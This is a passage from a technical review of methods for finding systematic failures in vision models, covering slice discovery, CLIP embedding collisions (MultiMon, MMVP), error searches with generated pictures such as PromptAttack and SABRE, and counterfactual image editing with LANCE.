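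Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss the competing descriptions. They also propose showing people counter-evidence, which in the zebra example would be the 900 pictures the model got right.

### Checking the complete slice

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning from Johnson and colleagues that when a model fails on the slice a tool found, it often does not fail on the complete slice. The paper's own tool, SemSlicer, is designed to collect the complete slice. The user supplies a description, and a language model decides whether each item in the dataset fits it.

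A test of SemSlicer on text used 26 slices whose members were already known. The models under test did significantly worse than average on 7 of these slices. SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all 7 weaknesses and gave one false alarm, even though many of its versions did not closely match the known slices.

Some mismatches came from mistakes in the known slices. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had included and human labellers had left out, and judged that 24 belonged. A benchmark with incomplete labels will therefore make a tool look less precise than it is.

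Seeing the complete slice can also help a user refine its description. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and found that many only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised they wanted texts about power imbalance, and SemSlicer made new slices for that.

Some later work on images still relies on coherence or user preference. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a higher error rate in each group, but also calls for groups that are "as coherent as possible". Coherence makes a group easier to describe but does not ensure that the description is right. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including coverage, but their preference does not show whether the tool leads people to correct hypotheses.

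### Why a count of failures does not measure coverage

A search that generates its own questions or pictures has no list of known failures to check its results against, so researchers usually report how efficiently it finds failures. Jain and colleagues trained a model to write questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. The best version of this question-writing model had a failure discovery rate of 51%, compared with 40% for the strongest method without this kind of training. Duan and colleagues report how many failures their tool, VLTest, finds per thousand calls to the target model. Researchers can't tell from these figures whether a search that finds 50 distinct failures has found half of the target model's failures or a twentieth of them.

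The number of failures may not show how varied they are. VLTest found about 1.3 times as many failures as one comparison method, but its failures involved more than three times as many distinct variants of each starting input.

The total also depends on how finely someone divides the failures. A weakness on zebras can count as one failure, or as two if a tool separates zebras with people from zebras without people. Plumb and colleagues say checking every meaningful subset of a real dataset is impractical.

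Finding no failures is weak evidence too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a model can have a real chance of failing on a prompt and still pass every trial. If the model fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, so a failure that occurs 2% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning about human testers and adds that the choice of testers, their instructions and their tools affect which risks they find.

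No study appears to have estimated the total number of systematic failures in a multimodal model. For ordinary programs, software engineers estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between independent inspectors' findings. Suppose one inspector finds 40 faults and another finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second inspector has found half of the first one's faults, and so has probably found about half of all the faults, which makes the total about 60. Two image searches that both use CLIP or the same language model would not be independent. They would tend to find the same failures, so the estimate would be too low.

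Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate something different for ordinary software: the chance that the next user meets a defect that testers have not seen. Their estimate is

s / n

where n is the number of times users met a defect during testing and s is the number of defects that came up exactly once. If 200 reports include 10 defects that appeared once each, the estimate is 5%. Many one-off defects suggest that many others remain unseen.

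The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples. Predicting how many new kinds of defect will appear is harder. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that a standard estimate can become unstable when the additional sample is larger than the original one.

This formula would have a further problem in an automated image search. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that when a program generates the tests, the frequency of a bug reflects how the program chooses its inputs, not how people use the software. For an image search, s/n would estimate the chance that the next failure found by the same search is of a new kind. The estimate would leave out failures that the language model never proposes or the image generator cannot draw, however often users encountered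 them.

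## Inputs that a shared encoder cannot tell apart

Slice discovery depends on labelled pictures, which image generators lack because many different pictures could be correct for "a table with a few cups". MultiMon, which Tong and colleagues built in 2023, avoids the need for labels by looking for two sentences that have different meanings but lead to the same output.

### One output for two meanings

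Suppose an image generator draws the same picture for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". Whether it shows three cups or thirty, it can't be right for both sentences, so the generator has failed on at least one of them. In symbols, let f(a) and f(b) be the outputs for inputs a and b, and let R(a) and R(b) be the sets of outputs that would be correct. Then

if f(a) = f(b) and R(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅, then f is wrong on a, on b, or on both.

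Tong and colleagues call this erroneous agreement. We can't tell from this inference which output is wrong, and it only works if the sentences are incompatible, not merely different. For example, GPT-4 wrote the pair "A table with several books" and "A table with a few books" for MultiMon, but a picture of four books arguably suits both.

Generating an image for every sentence would be slow, since some generators took more than a minute per output. But many generators of the time first converted the sentence into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP gives two sentences nearly the same vector, the rest of the generator has little information to tell them apart. A program can find such pairs, called embedding collisions, by comparing vectors, without generating any images.

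This shortcut weakens the argument, because the vectors are close but not identical. A generator could in principle use the small difference between them, so only an experiment can show whether a collision leads to a wrong picture.

### From a pair of sentences to a general pattern

MultiMon starts with a large stock of sentences. The team used 616,767 captions from COCO and 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a collection made for research on whether one sentence follows from another. The COCO captions alone form about 190 billion possible pairs. From each collection, the program selects

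the 150 pairs with the highest cos(c(a), c(b)) among those with cos(r(a), r(b)) < 0.7

Here c is CLIP's vector for a sentence and r is the vector from the text-only encoder DistilRoBERTa. The 0.7 limit is meant to remove paraphrases such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house", which CLIP should place together. Tong and colleagues set it low to be safe, and acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above it, so the filter also discards real collisions. The two sentences about cups are their example of a pair this stage should collect.

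GPT-4 then reads the 150 pairs and lists general types of error. Each description has to be specific enough for someone to produce more examples from it. The cups belong to the type it named "quantifiers", which at this point is only a hypothesis that the encoder does not separate words like "few", "some" and "many".

MultiMon tests the description by having GPT-4 write 82 new pairs from it, such as "A bowl with many apples" and "A bowl with few apples". A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. For quantifiers, 98.7% of the new pairs succeeded, so the problem extends well beyond cups. Some sentences of this kind, including "a shelf with few books", produced wrong pictures when the team gave them to image generators.

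### How the sentences and language models shape the list

GPT-4 named 14 patterns across the two collections. The table shows how often its new pairs collided for eight of them.

| Pattern | Example of a new pair | Pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | A bowl with many apples / few apples | 98.7% |
| Timing | A child opening a birthday present / about to open one | 96.2% |
| Who does what | A man teaching a woman / a woman teaching a man | 91.5% |
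| Presence or absence | A landscape with a river / without a river | 91.5% |
| Position | A cat on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6% |
| Number | Two children playing soccer / four children | 72.0% |
| Intensity | A light rain on the street / a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Action or state | A car driving down the road / parked at the side | 41.5% |

GPT-4 named 14 patterns. In the detailed results, 11 of them produced collisions at least half the time, although the paper's summary says 12. CLIP did worst on negation, where every new pair was above the threshold. Only 1.2% of the pairs for homonyms (words with several meanings) collided, so the test didn't support GPT-4's hypothesis about them.

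The list also depended on where the sentences came from. Only the COCO captions led to the timing pattern, and only SNLI led to the one about numbers. Tong and colleagues counted 2.1 million erroneous agreements in COCO, but only 150 pairs fitted into GPT-4's prompt, so a pattern that appeared only further down the ranking would have been missed.

Other language models found fewer patterns in the same material. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found eight. These counts are approximate because the team grouped rather different descriptions under one name. For instance, GPT-4's description of "homonyms" covered words with several meanings, while Claude's covered metaphors and abstract language.

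The choice of model mattered even more for writing the new pairs. Given GPT-4's description of the quantifier pattern, GPT-4 produced collisions 98.7% of the time, Claude 65.8% and GPT-3.5 never. A developer who used GPT-3.5 for this step would have concluded that CLIP handles quantifiers well. The success rate therefore reflects the skill of the model writing the tests as well as the weakness of the encoder.

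GPT-4 might already have known about CLIP's weaknesses from its training. To test whether the search through captions added much, the team asked it for patterns without showing it any pairs. It named only two of the 14, homonyms and "subtle differences". On average, 29.3% of the new pairs for these two patterns succeeded, compared with 43.9% when GPT-4 was shown the mined pairs. Mining therefore helped mainly by revealing the other 12 patterns. With GH-ESD, by contrast, the hypotheses that a language model proposed without seeing the data did better.

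Developers can also direct MultiMon towards failures that matter for a particular use. The team had GPT-3.5 keep only pairs whose difference mattered for self-driving cars, and GPT-4 then named five patterns. For four of these, more than 95% of the new pairs collided. One pair was "The car is turning left" and "The car will turn left". A still picture of a car at a junction might suit both sentences, so this collision is more clearly a problem for a video generator.

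### Whether the collisions lead to wrong pictures

So far, CLIP both selects the pairs and grades them. To check the results without relying on CLIP's grades, two of the researchers labelled pictures by hand. They used 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline, which began with random pairs of COCO captions and then followed the same steps. For each pair, they picked one of four image generators at random (Midjourney 5.1 or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion) to make pictures from both sentences.

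The labellers saw one picture at a time, along with both sentences, and did not know which method had produced the pair. They decided whether the picture matched the first sentence, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they matched at least one of its two pictures to the wrong sentence or to neither. By this measure, Tong and colleagues found that 80% of MultiMon's pairs were failures, compared with 20.5% of the baseline's.

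This is strong evidence that MultiMon finds sentences that image generators get wrong. The 80% may be slightly too high, because the labellers marked about 9% of MultiMon's prompt pairs as visually identical. A labeller can only guess on such a pair, and two guesses will include at least one mistake three times out of four. If the team left these pairs in the count, they could account for about seven of the 80 failures.

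It is less clear how many of the errors CLIP caused. One baseline pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". These scenes differ in so many ways that even a poor picture will fit its own sentence better than the other. MultiMon's pairs often differ by only a word or two, so the generator has to get one detail right. A fairer baseline would use pairs that differ just as little but to which CLIP gives clearly different embeddings. CLIP is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since many of the same sentences also failed on image generators with other text encoders.

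The team also used the labels to choose the threshold of 0.88. The share of pairs that failed rose fairly steadily as CLIP similarity increased, and they set the threshold where it jumped, to 65%. About a third of pairs just above the threshold therefore won't produce a wrong picture. The 98.7% for quantifiers is a rate of collisions, so the rate of wrong pictures may be lower. Tong and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the model, so developers can't assume that 0.88 suits a newer generator.

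### Photographs that CLIP merges

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to photographs. Many vision-language models process pictures with CLIP's image encoder. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to a dog facing left and a dog facing right, the model may say that both dogs face left.

The team searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without text, and the team used it to estimate how different two pictures look. They then examined the pairs themselves and wrote questions about details CLIP missed, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

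A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets half the questions right but no pairs, so a score can fall below chance. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Apart from GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, every model scored below 25%, including the open model LLaVA-1.5 at 24.7%. Swapping the order of the answer options barely changed GPT-4V's score.

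GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, text and viewpoint. The team then measured whether vision-language models did poorly on the same patterns as CLIP. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. But it was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, closed Google models whose encoders outsiders could not inspect. It was only 0.31 for GPT-4V. These figures are imprecise because there are only nine patterns, so a measured 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some patterns may also be hard for any model, regardless of its encoder.

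Changing the encoder is a more direct test. When the researchers fed LLaVA-1.5 the outputs of both CLIP and DINOv2, its score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% at the same image resolution. This test favours DINOv2, because the researchers had chosen pairs that DINOv2 separates. With MAE, an image-only encoder not used to select the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 reached 27.3% at a lower resolution, a gain of only four pairs out of 150. The older LLaVA improved more with DINOv2, from 5.5% to 16.7%. The encoder seems to be part of the problem, but replacing or supplementing it solved only a small part of the benchmark.

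### Later results on these pairs

Vision-language models have improved greatly on MMVP since then. By March 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed top accuracies of about 85% to 86%, but it did not name the models or the scoring rule. The rule matters because researchers score MMVP either per question or per pair, which is stricter. *ESC* (2026), for example, reports both. If Wizwand's figures are per question, the best models may get as few as 71% of pairs right. That would still be nearly twice GPT-4V's score, but well below the volunteers' minimum of 91%.

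Recent models still have weaknesses on other tests of this kind. On three groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 56% and 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84%.

The original CLIP models, whose weights are fixed, still fail. MMVP-VLM, a version of the benchmark for encoders, has 15 pairs for each of the nine patterns, and the encoder must match two pictures to two captions. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports scores of 12.6% and 17.8% for two original CLIP models. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, ten encoders of the CLIP type scored between 19% and 39%, and increasing their size or training data helped with only two patterns.

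Comparisons between the original CLIP and its successors need care, however. As *un²CLIP* (2025) points out, the researchers collected these pairs by searching for the original model's mistakes, so a newer encoder may do better simply because it makes different mistakes. Scores for single patterns are also coarse, since one pair changes them by nearly seven percentage points.

### When the second encoder is wrong

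Both searches rely on a second encoder to decide which inputs are really different, but that encoder makes mistakes too. *Cross the Gap* (2025) used photographs of cats and dogs to argue that CLIP's similarities between pictures are unreliable. It first removed every photograph that CLIP matched to the wrong animal's name. CLIP's similarity scores for many pairs of a dog and a cat were still as high as those for pairs of dogs.

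Herzog and Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with other encoders in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100 at using one photograph to find others of the same animal. DINOv2, the encoder that *Eyes Wide Shut?* treats as the standard, scored only 81.8, and the newer DINOv3 scored 84.3.

When the search started from a written phrase instead of a photograph, CLIP scored 99.3. Its vectors clearly separate cats from dogs, but the similarity of two photographs also depends on everything else they show, so a dog and a cat may have similar vectors because they share a pose or background. Herzog and Wang conclude that this is normal behaviour, not a fault in CLIP. In a search based on collisions, high similarity therefore does not prove that the encoder has lost a particular detail, nor does low similarity prove that two pictures differ in a way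 that matters.

Similarity scores also mean different things in different encoders. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders' similarity scores for the same pairs of COCO photographs. CLIP's scores typically differed from DINOv3's by about 0.55, on a scale from −1 to 1. For captions, CLIP's scores differed from a text-only encoder's by about the same amount. Thresholds such as 0.95 for CLIP and 0.6 for DINOv2 can therefore help rank unusual pairs, but the gap between them does not measure the size of an error.

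Human checks can remove many of the false leads. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) similarly searched COCO for pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55. The team kept the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, and people wrote the questions. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) used no second encoder. The researchers took pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and judged by eye which ones looked clearly different, which avoids DINOv2's mistakes but takes more human work. MultiMon has no human check on the sentences it collects, so DistilRoBERTa's mistakes can end up in the list of examples given to GPT-4.

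### When a collision does no harm

A collision shows that one vector does not clearly encode a difference between two inputs, but the rest of the system may not depend on that vector. CLIP's image encoder produces a summary vector for the whole picture and, in the version LLaVA-1.5 uses, 576 vectors for small patches of it. CLIP's similarity score uses only the summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch vectors as input.

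*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with vision-language models that use the same frozen image encoder. One test used pairs of photographs that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photographs to their captions in 1.9% of pairs, whereas LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. The encoder's output contained the positions, but CLIP's usual comparison failed to use them.

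To find the source of the difference, Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector as its input. It scored 8.7% on the left-right pairs, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with the patches. Training CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's data did not help, so the extra data can't explain the gap.

LLaVA-1.5, converted into an encoder that gives each picture a single vector, got 95.1% of the left-right pairs right when its prompt included the question and none when the question was missing. A single vector can therefore preserve an object's position if the model is given the question beforehand.

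The advantage was smaller on MMVP, whose pairs are known CLIP collisions. Li and colleagues rewrote its questions as captions, so their scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. CLIP got 14.0% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%, and LLaMA-3-V, another model with the same encoder, got 50.0%. The collisions were useful for finding hard questions, but the encoder had lost less visual information than they suggested.

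The same caution applies to MultiMon, which compares one vector per sentence. An image generator that also reads a separate vector for each word may still receive the difference between "few" and "many". A system can also fail without any collision. Gideoni and colleagues trace many failures of vision-language models to the step that translates between pictures and language, which a search for collisions inside one encoder would not examine.

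## Testing image classifiers on generated pictures

Generated pictures can test the whole system, whereas a search for embedding collisions examines only an encoder. The prompt used to generate each picture also provides the correct answer.

### From misread flies to "on a flower"

Wiles and colleagues found that ResNet-50 mistakes flies on flowers for bees. Their search began with a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." They used Imagen, Google's image generator, to make pictures from this prompt and measured the classifier's baseline failure rate on them. They counted only serious errors, in which the classifier's top three guesses included neither the right class nor a closely related one.

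Flamingo, a captioning model from DeepMind, then describes the misclassified pictures in a few short sentences. One caption included a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and the colour green. To test whether these details make failures more likely, the program adds the caption to the plain prompt, generates new pictures and measures the failure rate again.

If the rate rises, the program looks for the words responsible. It tries each sentence of the caption alone, then drops adjectives such as "yellow" from the most promising one. For flies, this led to "it is on a flower".

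| Prompt | Serious errors of any kind | Errors towards the chosen wrong class | Pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.00022% (snow leopard) | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | 0.0032% | 625,000 |
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chain-link fence) | 4.3 million |
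| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% | 1,200 |

### How a 3,721-fold increase can still be a rare error

ResNet-50 mistook about one in 200,000 crayfish for a chain-link fence when the pictures came from the plain prompt, and about one in 58 when the prompt included a net. Wiles and colleagues report this as a 3,721-fold increase, which is so large because the starting rate was almost zero.

Serious errors overall, which included mistaking crayfish for honeycomb, window screens or spider webs, rose only sevenfold. The practical importance of the fence error also depends on how common nets are. If one crayfish picture in a hundred showed a net, the classifier would mistake a crayfish in a net for a fence in about one crayfish picture in 5,800.

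For each prompt, the program kept generating pictures until it had 20 errors towards the chosen class. If that took N pictures, the estimated rate and its relative standard error are

rate = 20 / N, relative error ≈ 1 / √20 ≈ 22%

The relative error is the same however rare the mistake is. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 1.5 times the estimate, or 0.44% to 1.07% for flies on flowers. A ratio of two such rates is less certain, so the 3,721-fold increase might be 2,000-fold or 7,000-fold, but chance can't explain an increase of that size. The stopping rule also requires many pictures when errors are rare. The three plain prompts accounted for about 14.8 million of the 15.4 million pictures in the table.

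The team repeated the fly and crayfish comparisons ten times, now counting only the classifier's top guess. On average, ResNet-50 mistook 0.58% of flies on flowers for bees, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs. With the plain prompt, the average rounded to zero.

### What the search started from

Wiles and colleagues picked the three classes at random, but they chose by hand which wrong answers to look for. For Persian cats, "lynx" made up 87.3% of the classifier's serious errors, but the team looked for "snow leopard", which was over 400 times rarer. When an error is that rare to begin with, a search can find a huge relative increase in its rate.

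The team reported 36 further pairs of classes, this time counting as an error any top guess outside the correct class's immediate family. The median increase in error rate was about thirteenfold, and in nine pairs the rate rose by more than ten percentage points. For example, ResNet-50 mistook 0.30% of jeeps for snowplows with the plain prompt and 17.86% when the prompt put them in snow.

To look for causes, the researchers examined training pictures that resembled some of the misclassified ones. One classifier had mistaken a generated picture of a mushroom for a snail. The ten training pictures with the most similar vectors all showed snails and shared features with the generated picture, such as a human hand. The classifier may have learned to associate hands with snails, but similar vectors don't prove that the hand caused the error.

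The search can miss a stronger failure than the one it reports. For Persian cats, it selected a green background, which raised the rate of misclassification as snow leopards to 0.0032%. In a separate test with cats walking in snow, that rate was 0.016%, and the rate of all serious errors reached 8.15%. The search starts from errors on pictures that Imagen generates without further instructions. If Imagen seldom adds snow to a plain Persian cat, the captions will rarely mention it.

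One remedy is to start from more varied scenes. In a second experiment, Wiles and colleagues captioned the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, which classifiers often get wrong. They generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption and kept some of the errors, which gave 12,332 pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The search then depends on existing photographs again.

### Writing the conditions into the prompt

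PromptAttack, the 2023 tool by Metzen and colleagues, writes combinations of values from its expert-written attribute lists into the prompts, so it doesn't rely on the generator to produce unusual scenes by chance.

The team compared a plain prompt with detailed ones on 100 subgroups of cars, defined by five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car. They generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that named each subgroup equally often, then used CLIP to sort the pictures by subgroup. With the plain prompt, the rarest subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. With the detailed prompts, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%, where an even split would be 1%. CLIP placed about 89% of the pictures from the detailed prompts in the subgroup that the prompt had named.

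For longer lists of attributes, Metzen and colleagues use combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering in which every combination of a few values appears in at least one test.

Suppose a developer wants to vary a minivan's colour, the weather and the viewpoint, with two values each. There are eight full combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Colour | Weather | Viewpoint |
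|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange | Sunny | Front |
| 2 | Orange | Snowy | Rear |
| 3 | White | Sunny | Rear |
| 4 | White | Snowy | Front |

Orange and white each appear once with each kind of weather and once with each viewpoint. Sun and snow each appear with both viewpoints. These tests would expose a classifier that fails on every orange minivan in snow, but they would miss one that fails only when such a minivan is seen from the front. The developer would need all eight tests to cover every combination of three values.

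In the main experiment, the minivans had four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds:

4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups

The team covered every combination of three values with 1,230 subgroups. This is close to the smallest possible number, because colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations and each subgroup can include only one of them. At 16 pictures per subgroup, the search needed 19,680 pictures instead of about 300,000. It could still miss a failure that depends on four or five particular values.

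PromptAttack ranks the subgroups by

R = median over the 16 pictures of (1 − the classifier's probability for the correct class)

To look for one particular wrong answer, it uses the median probability of that answer instead. Either way, it is suited to failures that affect much of a subgroup. It would almost certainly miss that flies on flowers are sometimes mistaken for bees. At an error rate of 0.72%, there is only an 11% chance that any of 16 flies would be mistaken for a bee, and a single error would barely change the median.

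### Recovering planted errors

To test PromptAttack on known failures, Metzen and colleagues built 20 faulty classifiers without training any. Each used CLIP to decide whether a picture matched "an image of a car" or "an image of a truck". To plant a weakness on red vans in forests, for instance, they would add three phrases and take the lowest similarity:

s = min(cos(x, "red car"), cos(x, "car with forest background"), cos(x, "van"))

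Here x is the picture's vector, and each phrase, shortened here, stands for its vector. The classifier treats a high s as further evidence for "truck". Since s is high only when a picture fits all three phrases, the classifier is most likely to mistake red vans in forests for trucks.

PromptAttack generated pictures for all 100 car subgroups and ranked the subgroups. With 16 or more pictures per subgroup, the planted weakness came at or near the top. The method worked far better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with the newer versions 2 and 2.1. The researchers attribute this to version 1.5 following prompts more faithfully. In pictures from the newer versions, the car's colour often leaked into the background.

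A shared encoder may have helped too. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder from OpenAI, while version 2 uses a different one. The faulty classifiers were also built on CLIP, so they may have represented the phrases much as version 1.5 did.

The test was also easy in that the planted weaknesses used the same colours, backgrounds and types of car as the prompts. It shows that the generator and the ranking work together, but not that experts will list the attributes on which a real classifier fails. Chen and colleagues gave that job to a language model in HiBug2, but this can still miss failures that involve attributes the model does not list.

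### New errors in ImageNet classifiers

Metzen and colleagues then tested five ordinary ImageNet classifiers on minivans. VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25% of the pictures generated from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" as "snowplow". ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, did so for only 1%. The comparison helps to check the generator, because ConvNeXt-B could hardly have recognised the pictures as minivans if they showed snowplows.

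A third classifier, ViT-B/16, mistook 300 of 1,000 such minivans for snowplows. When the researchers changed only one attribute at a time, it consistently classified the examples as minivans, so a search that varied single attributes would have missed this failure. The researchers suggest that snowy forests and orange paint are more typical of snowplows, and that a rear view hides the absence of a plow.

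The team also looked for a notorious racist error, in which a classifier labels people as apes. They used two classifiers with about 21,000 classes but compared only the scores for "homo" and "ape". One classifier gave "ape" the higher score for up to 25% of the pictures from certain prompts, such as one for an old African man with long hair. For a larger version of the same classifier, the worst subgroups were mostly Arab women. The researchers caution that the pictures of the old African man looked alike, so the failure probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

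### Generated tests for vision-language models

Testing a vision-language model takes a question as well as a picture. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to write the picture prompt, the question and the correct answer from a short description of the weakness to be tested. Other models draw or edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then answers the questions, and the program keeps only those Gemini gets wrong. People check every remaining case and correct or reject it where necessary.

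The team used this method to test whether models base their answers on what a picture shows or on what is usually true of such scenes. Their 400 cases include chairs with five legs, furry ceramic mugs, and questions about the contents of a closed box, where the correct answer is "unknown". In July 2026, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 17.8% and 31.3% on average.

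In 100 of the cases, an editing model replaced an expected object with a surprising one, for example swapping a roll of tape in a warehouse for a bagel. The models detected the new object in 52% to 88% of these cases. But when asked whether the old object was still visible, they answered correctly in at most 33%.

These scores don't measure how often the models fail on unusual pictures. Suppose a model fails on one picture in twenty. If the program discards the other 19, the model will appear to fail on everything. The other five models' scores are more informative because their errors played no part in the selection, and all five still scored below 32%. But they may share weaknesses with Gemini, in which case the selection would lower their scores too.

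The program was meant to keep only questions that Gemini had got wrong, but Gemini later answered all four questions correctly in 52% of the cases about unexpected materials. This suggests that some of the original errors were unstable, although reviewers may have changed some of these cases by repairing the pictures or correcting the answers. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning in at least four of the models and asked for very short answers, so the scores may understate what the models can do with time to reason.

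Lan and colleagues built 20 counting cases from real photographs to test whether the generator had caused the errors. Gemini got 30% of these right, compared with 26% of the counting cases built from generated pictures. With only 20 cases, its true accuracy on the photographs could be from about 12% to 54%. The photographs had gone through the same kind of editing, so traces of the editing could still have caused the errors. If the photographs also went through the filter, a low score was likely in any case.

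### From a difference in prompts to a difference in scenes

Experiments with generated pictures support stronger causal claims than comparisons of existing photographs. Patients with chest drains differ from other patients in many ways, but the two batches of fly pictures differed systematically only in their prompts. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt therefore caused ResNet-50 to make more errors on Imagen's pictures.

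The flower may not be the only cause. The extra words may also have led Imagen to draw the insect closer up, blur the background, or even draw a different kind of fly. Hoverflies feed on flowers and look like bees, so if Imagen draws more of them when a prompt mentions a flower, that would explain part of the increase.

A generated picture may not match its prompt. PromptAttack found that ResNet-50 mistook some minivans for police vans when the prompt included "lightning", but the generator had usually drawn a well-lit scene without lightning. Changing the prompt did increase the errors, but a developer who collected photographs of thunderstorms would be investigating the wrong cause.

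Error rates on generated pictures can also differ greatly from those on photographs. On ImageNet's test photographs, ResNet-50's failure rates were 16% for Persian cats, 8% for flies and 18% for crayfish, roughly 17 to 145 times the rates on Imagen's pictures. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's pictures show more typical examples of each class. Some of the failures they found did recur with other generators and on photographs from the web.

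Even a comparison between two classifiers may not carry over from generated pictures to real photographs. When Metzen and colleagues collected 16 web photographs that matched the orange minivan prompt, VGG16 mistook eight for snowplows and ConvNeXt-B mistook six. Sixteen photographs are too few to compare the classifiers precisely, but ConvNeXt-B's error rate on them was clearly far above its 1% rate on generated minivans.

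*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) generates pictures in which a vision-language model detects an object that isn't there, then uses CLIP to find similar photographs on the web. It counts only the model's errors on the photographs, not on the generated pictures. For PaliGemma, an open model from Google, it found about 222,000 photographs that caused this error, in 3,895 groups. An object detector, not a person, decided that the object was absent, so these totals depend on the detector's accuracy.

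## Changing one thing in a picture

A prompt that puts a fly on a flower may also change the insect, the light and the distance from the camera. Researchers can avoid much of this by editing a single feature of an existing picture instead of generating a new one. They then show both versions to the target model. If the edit changed nothing else, that feature is the likely reason for any change in the model's answer.

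### What a pair can show

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right without a feature and 70 of 100 right with it. If the two sets show unrelated scenes, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. With edited pairs, we can see which answers changed. If ten went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is

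2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. Pairs give stronger evidence because a picture that is hard for other reasons is usually hard in both versions, so it doesn't blur the comparison.

Whether a model's answer should change depends on the edit. A classifier should still recognise a dog sled when schnauzers pull it, but if an edit removes a bicycle's handlebar, a model that still reports a handlebar is wrong.

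These designs can fail in different ways. If the editor accidentally blurs the sled, the model may make an error that has nothing to do with the dogs. In the bicycle example, the main danger is that the editor leaves part of the bicycle behind, because a model that reports the remains of a handlebar is correct.

An unchanged answer can also be correct when the picture contains other evidence for it. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose headlights an editor has removed. A model can still recognise the car by its tyres and windscreen, and is wrong only if it cites the headlights as its reason.

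### LANCE edits the caption, then the photograph

LANCE, a 2023 tool by Prabhu and colleagues, automated this kind of test for image classifiers. A captioner describes a photograph. A language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photograph might become a painting). Stable Diffusion, an image generator, edits the photograph to match the new caption, and the classifier labels both versions.

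LANCE discards a caption edit if the new words are close in meaning to the class name, because the edit might then change the correct answer. It also discards edits that barely change the meaning. To check the picture, it uses CLIP to measure whether the photograph changed in the same way as the caption:

agreement = cos(E(x′) − E(x), E(c′) − E(c))

Here x and c are the original photograph and caption, x′ and c′ are the edited ones, and E gives CLIP's vector for each. The edited picture must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

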